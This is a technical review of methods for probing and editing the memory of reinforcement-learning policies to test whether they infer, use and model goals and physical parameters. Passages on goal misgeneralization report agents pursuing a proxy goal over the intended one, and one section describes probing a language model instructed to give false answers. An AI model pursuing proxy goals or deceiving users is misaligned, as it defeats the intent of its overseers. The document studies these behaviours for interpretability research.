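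In the second attention layer, an estimating model attends to earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the state that followed each one. A recognizing model instead averages information about every pair of neighbouring states into a single vector, the task vector, which later parts of the network combine with the current state to make a prediction.

Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict either the chain's identity or the sequence's transition statistics from the task vector. Each quantity is informative about the other, so an ordinary probe might succeed at both. They therefore trained two sets of reference vectors, one designed to make identity decodable and the other to make the statistics decodable, and scored the task vector against them for each quantity. A score of 0 means the quantity was as decodable from the task vector as from the reference vectors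 designed for it, and 1 means it was only as decodable as from those designed for the other quantity.

Identity scored below 1 as long as the number of chains wasn't too large for the vector's size. The statistics always scored above 1, so they were harder to decode than they would have been as a by-product of encoding identity. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the task vector represents a posterior over the known chains. This comparison is more informative than high decoding accuracy for identity alone, which an estimating model could also produce.

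To test whether the model used this vector, they also ran the model on a sequence from chain A, saved the output of the second attention layer, and inserted that output while the model processed a sequence from a different chain, B. The model then predicted what chain A would do next from B's current state. So the task vector determined which chain's table the model applied, and information about the current state reached the prediction by another route.

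Finding a task vector does not by itself show that a model is recognizing known tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that could only average information about pairs. When they trained it on enough chains and gave it a vector of about 100 numbers or more, it predicted new chains nearly as well as the ideal estimator. Trained on few chains, it relied on recognition even with a vector large enough to hold the whole table.

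### Applying the tests to reinforcement learning

The patching test should transfer easily to a DPT model that places the query last. Researchers could save what the query token receives from the context in task A, insert it in task B, and check whether the model chooses the best action for A. If the model collects its own context, only the first action after the patch is a clear test of the patch. Later transitions come from task B and conflict with the inserted information, so if the model went back to acting as it does in B, that would not mean the patch had failed.

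The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains may not carry over, because they depend on network size and training. The models also differ in what they learn to predict. Predicting the next state depends on every transition probability, but a model that predicts optimal actions, like a policy trained only on reward, can do so without distinguishing two tasks that always require the same action.

A model that succeeds on held-out tasks may still be recognizing parts of tasks it saw in training. Laskin and colleagues tested a version of the dark room with an invisible key and an invisible door, each of which could be in any of 81 squares. They trained the model on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations, and it was nearly optimal on combinations that were mostly unseen. But 2,000 random combinations would include each key position and each door position about 25 times, so a model could solve a new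 combination by recognizing a familiar key position and then a familiar door position.

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on goals in 80 squares of a ten-by-ten room and tested it on goals in the other 20. Given a context of random movement that had earned an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. A model that could only recognize training tasks would have headed for one of the 80 training goals, so it could not have earned this much. But DPT did not need to estimate much, because when the context included a transition to the goal, it took a direct path there, which it could do by copying the coordinates next to the reward.

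A hidden parameter such as friction would make a harder test, because a single transition is not enough to determine its value. Researchers could train models on different numbers of friction values, then give them long contexts from environments with values in between. A model that only recognizes training tasks would settle on actions suited to the nearest training value, while a model that estimates friction would keep approaching the actions suited to the actual value.

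## Probing for the inferred reward or goal instead of the dynamics

Once an agent has found its goal, its behavior reveals the goal much more clearly than a walking robot's gait reveals friction. The agent is usually standing on the goal or heading straight for it, so a probe can decode the goal from the agent's position or recent actions, even if the memory holds nothing inferred from reward.

A model can infer a goal from behaviour without any record of reward. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Linear probes on its activations identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network.

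A policy may even stop storing its goal in memory once its behaviour reveals that goal. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) suggests this as a possible reason why a recurrent agent did worse after a reset. The agent controlled a simulated robot that had to run at a hidden target speed. Once the robot reached that speed, its own velocity indicated the target, so the agent no longer needed to remember it. Resetting the robot to the start removed that clue. A probe fitted while the robot was running might have predicted the target very accurately from traces of velocity in the memory state alone.

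### Goal given, goal inferred and goal pursued

Some policies receive the goal as an input. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, received the block's target orientation, and the blind navigation agent received its destination's coordinates. Decoding such a goal from memory shows only that the network stored an input.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded something slightly harder, the number of steps to a goal that the model could see. The average error was about 3 steps. Always guessing the average distance would give about the same error on an open 11-by-11 grid with random positions, so the figure means little without a baseline.

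Other policies have to infer the goal g from rewards, which they can do only if they receive the rewards as inputs. The ideal belief is

b(g) ∝ P(g) · Πₜ P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, g)

where rₜ is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. As with friction, the policy's choice of actions is not itself evidence.

The goal a policy pursues may differ from both the goal it was given and the goal that the rewards indicate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural objective and infer it from a trajectory τ:

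η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is a prior over reward functions, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the behaviour τ. The evidence in this formula is the behaviour, whereas in the previous one it was the reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. These agents had no memory and received no rewards as inputs, so training had fixed this goal in their weights. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

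An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after the reward that produced it has changed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze and then, in many cases, a different one. After the second stage, the agents still favoured colours and shapes from the first. To measure this, they placed pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for 276 pairs. One score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs. A probe for the current reward would not test for these older preferences.

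### Crossing goals with dynamics

Researchers can separate an inferred goal from behaviour by pairing every goal with every dynamics setting, fitting the probe on some pairs and testing it on the rest. Each goal and each setting should appear in the fitting set, so that only the combinations are new in the test set.

Consider a row of five cells, with the agent starting in cell 3 and the goal in cell 1 or cell 5. The controls are either normal or reversed, in which case pressing "left" moves the agent right. Once the agent has worked out the goal, it keeps pressing towards it:

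| Goal | Controls | Repeated command | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Normal | Left | Fit the probe |
| Cell 5 | Normal | Right | Fit the probe |
| Cell 1 | Reversed | Right | Fit the probe |
| Cell 5 | Reversed | Left | Test the probe |

Suppose the memory holds only the last command and the type of controls. A linear probe can predict the goal perfectly in the first three pairs, but any probe that does so will always get the fourth wrong. If the memory instead held the goal in the same form under both types of controls, a linear probe could predict it in all four.

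A probe would also decode the goal from a memory that holds only the agent's position, because the agent ends up at the goal whatever its controls are. To rule this out, researchers need matched histories in which the agent behaves the same but the reward evidence differs.

In the row of cells, let the goal end pay a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 on each visit, and the other end with probability 0.2. The researchers take over the controls, walk the agent to cell 1, then to cell 5, and back to cell 3, and record its memory there. The agent's positions are now the same in every environment, and its commands depend only on the controls. Only the two rewards can indicate the goal:

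| Reward at cell 1 | Reward at cell 5 | Ideal probability that the goal is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

An ideal observer would name the correct goal 80% of the time, but so would a probe of a memory that kept only the second reward. Telling whether the policy combined the two rewards therefore requires the probe's probabilities, not just its accuracy. After one reward at each end, a probe on the second reward alone would give cell 5 a probability of 0.8, whereas the correct value is 0.5.

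In 4% of environments, both rewards point to the wrong end. If the policy infers the goal properly from the rewards, a probe for the true goal should be wrong in these environments, so frequent success there would suggest that the true goal had leaked into the policy's inputs.

Using random actions also removes the influence of the agent's choices. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probes for the state of a hidden automaton, a simple rule-following machine, on the agent's own runs and on random play. An agent may keep the automaton in a few states, which makes the state easy to guess. The study therefore reports (accuracy − majority)/(1 − majority), where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. An accuracy of 95% gives a score of 0.5 if one state makes up 90% of the data.

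In both methods, the policy receives histories unlike those it would produce itself, which may put its memory into unusual states. A low probe score on such histories is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. After a matched history, the researchers can also return control to the policy and record which end the agent walks to. This measures the goal the agent pursues given the same reward evidence the probe had.

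### A belief about a hidden goal in VariBAD

Zintgraf and colleagues introduced VariBAD, a method that trains an agent's memory to represent a belief about its task. They demonstrated it on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal can be anywhere except around that corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. It has four attempts of 15 steps each and keeps its memory between them.

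The system has three parts:

1. A recurrent encoder receives the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs ten numbers, the means and standard deviations of a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution over a task code m.
2. A decoder receives a sample of m and predicts the probability of a reward in each of the 25 cells. Training scores these predictions on both past and future steps, so m has to carry information about cells the agent has not yet visited.
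3. A policy receives the agent's position and the ten numbers, and learns from reward.

The encoder and decoder maximize

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | τ₁:ₜ) ‖ q(m | τ₁:ₜ₋₁))

where τ is the whole trajectory and q is the encoder's distribution over m. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalizes large changes in the belief from one step to the next. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues did not train the encoder on the policy's reward at all.

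On a new goal, the decoder's probability for each cell fell to about zero once the agent had visited that cell and found no reward. When the agent found the goal, the variance of the code dropped close to zero. The paper shows this in plots of an example run but does not measure the error against the exact posterior, which would be easy to calculate here. If the goal cannot be in the starting cell or its three neighbours, each of the other 21 cells starts with a probability of about 5%. After the agent has ruled out ten, each of the remaining 11 should be at about 9%.

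Before the agent finds the goal, however, this belief is equivalent to a list of the cells it has visited, so a memory of the path alone would be enough to reproduce it. After the agent finds the goal, it stays there, so its position is enough. The clearest test would compare two runs with the same path, one with a reward in a certain cell and one without, and probe the memory after the agent has returned to the start.

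The policy's only information about the past is the ten numbers, so its efficient search must depend on them. But the policy does not use the decoder, and could extract different information from the numbers than the decoder does. The code may also mix goals with dynamics. For a simulated walker whose physical parameters varied, Zintgraf and colleagues got the best performance by training the code to predict only reward. Such a code could hold any information about the dynamics that helps predict reward.

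Removing the decoder and its training objective turns VariBAD into RL², a plain recurrent agent trained only on reward. Both agents came very close to the best possible return on the grid. VariBAD learned the exact optimal strategy in 4 of 20 training runs, and RL² in none. When the agents ran for more than the four attempts they had trained for, only RL² got worse. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute this to instability in its memory.

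They did not probe RL²'s memory for the goal. Recovering the goal from that memory would be more informative than recovering it with VariBAD's decoder, because RL² is not trained to produce a readable belief. According to *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025), systems that separate task inference from the policy typically need an additional objective like VariBAD's, since the policy's reward does not train the inference module.

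In Kuo and colleagues' hidden-goal cart task, the reward is a noisy measure of the cart's distance from a goal at +1 or −1 on a track. The agent trained only on reward earned near-optimal returns, even though its bottleneck matched the exact belief much less closely than that of the agent trained to predict. A probe could therefore fail on an agent that reliably reaches its goal. Interpreting a successful probe would also require matched histories, because a cart that has inferred its goal is already moving towards it, and the probe could be decoding that motion.

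### Editing a maze-solving policy's goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region of the maze, so heading for that corner was a good proxy for reaching it. The policy has no memory and observes the whole maze, so it doesn't have to infer the cheese's location.

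When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged. A model based on three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

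Halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to places in the maze. The team inspected the channels visually and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the policy's most likely action at the fork. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

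When the team raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the policy often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably has other circuits that track the cheese. The edits were least effective for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

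The network still represented the intended goal despite the proxy. Its activations encoded the cheese's location, which could affect behaviour but did not always determine where the policy went. In one example, the team inserted activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, and the policy did not head for the location those activations encoded. Even a probe that decoded the cheese's location perfectly would not predict where the policy went in such a case.

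Two other networks, trained with the cheese in the corner square or within two squares of it, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. Probing them for cheese elsewhere in the maze would show whether a network can track the intended goal without pursuing it.

### When the decoded goal and the pursued goal differ

Suppose we train a recurrent policy for the row of five cells only with the goal in cell 1. Its memory may still carry information about the rewards, as an untrained network's would, and a probe could predict the true goal on matched histories with up to 80% accuracy, even though the policy would go to cell 1 wherever the goal was.

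Training can also give the policy and the value function different goals. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues report that the value function learned to associate reward with a location, while the policy learned to move right. If the policy and value function share a memory, a probe of that memory may find the value function's goal instead of the policy's.

A probe can also fail on a policy that pursues the rewarded goal. Suppose the policy infers the goal and walks to the correct end, but remembers only which command to give. "Left" leads to cell 1 with normal controls and cell 5 with reversed ones, so a probe for the goal on this memory would do no better than guessing across the four pairs. Fitting a separate probe for each control setting would recover the goal.

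*LCLA* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a robot that follows spoken or written directions. As in rapid motor adaptation, a student learns to predict a better-informed teacher's code, in this case from images and language. Linear probes recovered the goal's relative position almost perfectly from the teacher's code, but their R² on the student's code was near zero. Yet the two codes led to the same steering direction 84% of the time. The student's code may represent the goal nonlinearly, or the student's steering may depend more on nearby obstacles. The probes were also trained and tested on only 215 episodes.

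Probing the weights is harder still. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes failed. The paper argues that so many sets of weights can implement the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. That may be true of the weights, but comparing the networks' outputs on the same inputs should still distinguish them, because they had learned different tasks.

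Behavioural tests need a control as well, because an agent that misses the intended goal may simply be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores policies on a suspected proxy goal, in levels where the two goals require different behaviour. A low score on the intended goal with a high score on the proxy indicates that the policy is capable but pursuing the proxy.

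Even if the agent always walks to the goal that the probe decodes, the rewards could have left one trace in memory that the probe detects and another that guides the agent. To test whether the agent uses the trace that the probe detects, researchers would have to edit the decoded goal, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese's location, and see whether the agent walks to the new goal.

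## Testing whether the policy uses what the probe reads

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the policy's actions. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, studied a walking controller whose hidden state has 128 numbers. A single linear layer computes the torques for 12 motors as weighted sums of these numbers. The torques therefore depend on at most 12 directions in the hidden state, which can change along at least 116 others without changing the current torques. If friction were encoded only along those other directions, a probe could still decode it perfectly. The friction information could affect later actions through the next memory update, but it might not.

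Compressing the history can also leave information in the memory state that the policy doesn't use, as happens in an untrained network. Or the policy may store something correlated with friction for another purpose, such as walking speed to time its steps.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes on language models predicted a grammatical property, such as verb tense, about equally well whether or not the training task required it. This held even when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so the information did not come from earlier training.

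Researchers can test whether a policy uses a parameter by erasing the decoded information from its memory, shifting that information to a different value, swapping in a memory from another environment, or clamping some of the units.

### Erasing the probe's direction

For a linear probe, θ̂ = w·m + b, erasure removes the part of the memory state m that lies along w:

m′ = m − (w·m / ‖w‖²) · w

After the erasure, w·m′ = 0, so the probe outputs b in every environment. If the policy uses the information the probe reads, its behaviour should stop varying with θ. A walking robot would take the same strides on slippery and high-grip floors but otherwise walk normally. The next observation may restore the information, so researchers need to repeat the erasure at every step.

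After erasure, the probe always predicts the constant b, which may not be a neutral value. If friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 and b is 0.9, the probe predicts high friction for every floor, and the policy may also act as if every floor has high grip. Replacing w·m in the formula with w·(m − m̄), where m̄ is the average memory state, makes the probe predict the average friction instead.

Erasing one direction can also leave much of the information in place. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, m₁ = θ + e and m₂ = e, where e is unrelated to θ and has half its standard deviation. A linear probe recovers θ exactly by subtracting m₂ from m₁. Erasing the probe's direction replaces both numbers with their average, θ/2 + e, and a new probe can still predict θ from this with an R² of 0.5. A policy that continues to adapt may be using what remains, so researchers should refit the probe after each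 erasure and remove further directions until the refitted probe does no better than guessing.

If the erased direction also carries other information, such as speed, the robot may stumble for reasons unrelated to friction. The test could then wrongly suggest that the policy uses the friction information the probe reads.

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines erasure in a language model instructed to give wrong answers about factual statements. A linear probe on the model's activations separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study ranks 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in them. Only 12 features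 are in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model depends on the probe's direction, since erasing it flips 18% of answers. But the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features produce this effect. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flips fewer answers than removing the 16 shared features, even though it takes away more than twice as much of the activation. Removing larger sets of shared features flips up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that rank highly only for the probe.

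Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". The edit therefore pushed the model towards "false" instead of leaving it undecided. Erasing information about friction from a policy's memory could similarly push a robot towards the behaviour suited to one kind of floor.

### Shifting the decoded value

Researchers can instead set the probe's prediction to a chosen value θ*:

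m′ = m + ((θ* − θ̂) / ‖w‖²) · w

To test whether the policy uses what the probe reads, we can make the smallest change to the memory that causes the probe to predict a chosen value θ*. If the policy uses this information, its action should move towards the one suited to θ*. Larger shifts should move the action further, and reversing the shift should move it the other way. Damage to the memory is unlikely to produce this pattern.

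Editing a parameter may require a different direction from the one that reads it best. In the two-number memory, a real increase in θ changes only m₁. A shift along the probe's direction raises m₁ and lowers m₂ by the same amount, so it also changes e. If e tracks the phase of the robot's stride, the edit will disturb the gait. Shifting along the difference between the average memory states for low and high friction avoids changing e, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

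In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a version of this edit for categories. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The team fitted linear probes for the agent's future moves, edited the network's memory to change a probe's prediction, and measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The F1 score in the table measures prediction accuracy, with a maximum of 100.

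| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

These probes decode future moves rather than environment parameters, but the results show that a good probe score can be weak evidence that the policy uses the decoded information. The probe for the next box predicts well, yet editing its direction rarely changes what the agent does.

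The network may still use this information despite the low percentages. The team edited only the square currently occupied by the box, target or agent, and suggests that activations for other squares still contradicted the edit. Weak edits may also do nothing, while strong ones can cause random actions. The agent also resisted edits that would have made it push a box somewhere it could not be recovered. When the team tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted the edit as successful if any of them worked, the success rate for box direction rose from 49% to 82.5%.

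*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made similar edits to a Sokoban agent's cell state. It also tested whether edits could make the agent act optimally in levels where it otherwise would not. An improvement is especially good evidence that the policy uses what the probe reads, because damaging a network rarely makes it play better.

### Swapping memories between environments

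A swap replaces a policy's whole memory state with one recorded in another environment. If the policy uses its belief about friction, its next action should resemble the one it would take in that other environment.

A whole memory also contains the robot's speed, the phase of its stride and whatever else the policy tracks, so the two episodes need to match in these respects. Researchers should also swap memories between episodes with the same friction, to measure how much the swap itself disturbs the policy. Even a successful transplant can leave doubts about the original policy, as it did with the blind navigation agents, because the recipient had been trained to use the transplanted memory.

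*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* swapped beliefs between simulated doors that looked different but opened the same way. Its policy has a separate belief vector, which the system adjusts after each attempt so that a model of the dynamics better predicts what happened. The researchers adjusted the vector using three failed attempts on door A, then gave it to the policy in front of door B, which was closed.

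Across 236 pairs of doors, 91% of the policy's highest-weighted candidate actions matched the way door B opened when the policy used a belief vector adjusted on door A. The match rate was 89% with a vector adjusted on door B and 26% with an unadjusted vector; chance was 25%. The policy therefore uses the belief vector, and the useful information in it is not specific to door A. The design partly explains why the policy uses the vector, which is its only source of information about past attempts.

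A more demanding test would replace the policy's belief about a push door with its belief about a pull door. If the policy uses the belief, it should then try to pull the push door.

### Clamping units

Clamping holds chosen units at fixed values throughout an episode, so new observations cannot restore them. If researchers clamp friction units at values typical of slippery floors, a robot that uses those units should walk as if every floor were slippery.

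Clamping may have no effect if other units carry the same information, as may have happened with Chamachot's humanoid. It may also have too large an effect, because a unit that varies with friction may vary with the stride as well.

In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) clamped a simulated humanoid's entire motor memory, setting all 3,609 numbers in it to zero before every action. The robot completed 19 of 21 walks with its memory intact, but with the memory cleared it failed every walk within 1.3 seconds. The robot clearly depends on its memory, but it may need that memory only to coordinate its stride, so the failures are not evidence that it uses any particular environment parameter.

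The same controller has a separate memory for processing depth images. Clearing it at 252 recorded moments changed no actions. The depth-processing branch's output was zero throughout the walks, all of which used blank depth images. A probe might have decoded something from this memory, but that information could not have affected the robot during those walks.

Other controllers depend less on memory. Rush and colleagues report that their less robust walking controller kept walking when they set its memory to zero. They interpret this as a sign that it relied more on current sensor readings.

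### A worked example with grip force

In an invented experiment, a two-fingered robot hand holds a 0.5 kg object, which weighs about 4.9 newtons (N). To keep it from slipping, each finger must press with at least 4.9/(2μ) N, where μ is the friction coefficient. The minimum is 4.9 N for a high-friction object (μ = 0.5) and 8.2 N for a low-friction one (μ = 0.3). After a few seconds of handling, the policy leaves a small safety margin, pressing with 6 N on high-friction objects and 10 N on low-friction ones.

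The researchers pause a high-friction episode while the hand is still, change only the memory, and record the next grip force:

| Memory used in the high-friction episode | Next grip force |
|---|---|
| Original memory | 6.0 N |
| Memory from another high-friction episode | 6.1 N |
| Original memory, shifted in a random direction | 6.2 N on average, mostly 5 to 7.5 N |
| Memory from a low-friction episode | 9.0 N |

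The random shifts move the memory as far as the low-friction swap does but change the grip much less. A policy that had really handled a low-friction object would press with 10 N, so the swap produces (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 75%, of the full change. The remaining 25% may depend on the current observation, which still comes from a high-friction object.

The hand still holds the object after this swap, because 9 N is more than enough. Now suppose the researchers do the reverse, placing a high-friction memory in a low-friction episode. If the grip again moves 75% of the way, it falls from 10 N to 7 N. The object needs 8.2 N, so it slips, even though the grip changed by the same amount as in the first swap.

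Neither swap shows that the memory represents friction. A heavier object also needs a firmer grip, and at μ = 0.5 a 0.83 kg object would need the same 8.2 N, so the memory might encode only the required force. More generally, *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) points out that different sets of physical parameters can produce nearly the same dynamics.

A second behaviour, such as sliding the object across a table, could separate these explanations if the object's surface also affects friction with the table. After receiving the low-friction memory, the policy should push less hard if the memory represents low friction, harder if it represents a heavy object, and just as hard as before if it encodes only the required grip.

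### How feedback hides or exaggerates an effect

After an edit, the policy continues to receive observations that contradict it. An ideal observer provides a rough expectation for how long the edit should last. In the earlier Gaussian example, the estimate after n measurements is their total divided by n + 4. If researchers shift that estimate by δ, the shift remaining after k more measurements is

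δ · (n + 4)/(n + k + 4)

If the edit comes after n measurements, half of its effect is gone after another n + 4. That is 16 more measurements for an edit after 12, and 40 more for an edit after 36. A policy that accumulates evidence should therefore recover more slowly from later edits, whereas one that estimates friction only from its last few observations should recover equally quickly whenever the edit comes.

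Rush and colleagues pushed a walking controller's memory along its main directions of variation while a simulated four-legged robot walked at 2 metres per second. The memory went back to its usual pattern in less than half a gait cycle. An edit that disappears this quickly may have no measurable effect on the return for the whole episode, even if it briefly changed the robot's actions a lot.

The effect also depended on timing. Pushing the memory in the direction it was already moving shifted the phase of the gait, but the same push made later, when the memory was moving at right angles to it, had almost no effect. An edit meant to change friction could therefore alter the robot's steps just by moving the memory forwards or backwards in its cycle. Random shifts are a fair comparison only if researchers make them at the same phases of the stride as the edit.

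Recovery also depends on the environment. After Li and colleagues disturbed the memory loops, they could take much longer to re-form in two games with moving enemies or prey.

Editing a memory may also produce a state that the policy could never reach. Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so shifting an entry to 1.4 creates an impossible state, and the resulting action is little guide to normal behaviour. Swapping in a real memory avoids this, but can still pair that memory with observations that would never accompany it. Comparing the edited state with its nearest neighbours among recorded states can reveal the more obvious problems.

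For these reasons, researchers should measure the effects of an edit in this order:

1. **Immediate action change.** Give the policy the same observation with the original and the edited memory, and compare the two actions, a and a′. Let a* be the action that the policy takes after really experiencing the other parameter value. The score (a′ − a)·(a* − a)/‖a* − a‖² is 1 if the edit produces the full expected change and 0 if it produces none of it. It is negative if the action moves the wrong way. Guan and colleagues measured the largest change in any part of the action, which captures the size of an effect but not whether it is in the expected direction.
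2. **Recovery time.** Count the steps until half of the action change has disappeared. Then repeat the test while replaying the observations from the unedited episode. During a replay, the robot's altered movements cannot affect what the policy observes, so the difference between the two recovery times shows how much those movements contributed to the correction.
3. **Return.** Let the episode continue normally and measure whether the edit affected success.

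After editing an LSTM's cell state, researchers should measure the change in the policy's actions over several steps, because the edit may not affect the hidden state immediately.

If the edit does not change the return, the policy may still use the parameter. It may have corrected the edit in time, used another copy of the information, or succeeded with the wrong behaviour, as the robot hand did with its 9 N grip. The current observation may also have made the belief unnecessary just then. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, many training examples showed doors that were already partly open, where the observation alone indicated what to do, and the policy learned to ignore its belief. An additional training objective kept the belief informative and raised success from 73% to 97%. A test using only partly open doors could miss that a policy relies on its belief when a door is closed.

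A large drop in return is also ambiguous. The edit may have shifted the gait, removed correlated information or put the network into an unfamiliar state. Any of these could make the robot fall, even if the policy never used the parameter the probe decoded.

### A scale of evidence for use

Each row of this scale requires stronger evidence than the one above it.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
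| A probe decodes the parameter better than the baselines do | The information is present |
| Clearing the whole memory changes behaviour | The policy uses its memory for something |
| Editing the decoded information changes the next action more than matched random edits do | The policy uses this part of its memory |
| The action moves towards the one suited to the new value, and the reverse edit has the reverse effect | The policy acts on the parameter or something closely tied to it |
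| The edit also correctly changes other behaviours that depend on the parameter, and leaves unrelated behaviours alone | The policy uses the parameter itself |

OpenAI's memory resets and the clearing of the humanoid's memory reach only the second row. The Sokoban edits to box direction go further, but they concern future moves. The door experiment is close to the fourth row, but it includes no swap between doors that open differently, and its belief vector was built into the system. For robots trained only on reward, the experiments described so far on size, mass and friction go no further than the second row. The grip-force swaps would reach the fourth row, and adding the sliding test would begin to address the fifth.

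## From a decodable parameter to a claim about an internal world model

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck so that it slides 1 m and stops on a mark. A puck that leaves the arm at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. The correct speed is therefore 2.0 m/s when μ = 0.2 and 2.8 m/s when μ = 0.4. Even if interventions show that the policy uses the friction encoded in its memory to set the speed of its push, it may have learned only which speed goes with which friction, without learning that a puck pushed twice as fast would slide four times as far.

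A world model would supply that prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In reinforcement learning it usually means an approximation of the transition rule T(s′ | s, a, θ), which gives the likely results of any action, whether or not the policy would take it.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

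| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The memory encodes friction | A probe predicts friction in new environments better than the baselines do |
| The encoded friction determines behaviour | Editing it changes the push to one suited to the new value |
| The network predicts what follows from friction and a push | Its activations indicate the puck's motion in advance, and the prediction changes correctly when friction or the push changes |
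| It also does so for pushes it would not make | The prediction stays correct when researchers supply a push far from the policy's own |

A parameter probe supports only the claim in the first row. Even a probe that predicts the puck's next position may add little evidence, because the policy's push depends only on friction, and so does the motion that follows. A probe could therefore predict that motion from a memory that encodes only friction.

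Varying the push makes the test harder, but a flexible probe can still calculate the sliding distance itself. If it receives the memory and the launch speed, it can learn v²/(2μg) from examples, and the model of the puck is then in the probe's weights. Researchers can check for this by training an identical probe on the true friction and the launch speed. If this second probe predicts equally well, the memory may have contributed only friction. A linear probe would provide more convincing evidence if it could read the sliding distance from the network's activations after the network received the launch speed but before it observed the result. No weighted sum of friction and speed equals v²/(2μg), so the network would have had to do the calculation.

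Many adaptive policies have no direct need to predict the result of an action in advance. The recurrent branch in Peng and colleagues' pushing arm, for example, receives each action together with the state that followed it.

### The good regulator theorem

Some theorems offer a way around these difficulties by inferring a model from an agent's competence alone. The oldest is about regulators, which are devices that hold some outcome steady. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that if a regulator works as well as possible and has no needless complexity, it must have the same structure as the system it controls.

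They proved something much weaker. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Such a function can be trivial. If closing a valve keeps the pressure in a tank constant whatever the pump does, a regulator that always closes the valve is optimal for any pump. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* cites the mathematician John Baez, who also doubts that the original paper proves what its title claims.

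### Agents that cope with announced changes

Richens and Everitt proved a more precise result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. Each change is an intervention that the agent is told about, such as fixing or shifting the value of a variable. Suppose the agent's expected utility stays within δ of the best possible for every such intervention on every variable, and for every random mixture of interventions. Its decisions then almost always determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. For small δ, the errors in that model grow in proportion to δ.

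The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a floor is slippery, and floors are slippery with probability p. Researchers tell the agent that, with probability q, someone has oiled the floor, which always makes it slippery. The floor is then slippery with probability q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes once this passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Repeating the test with the weather fixed at rain, then at dry, would show how rain affects the floor.

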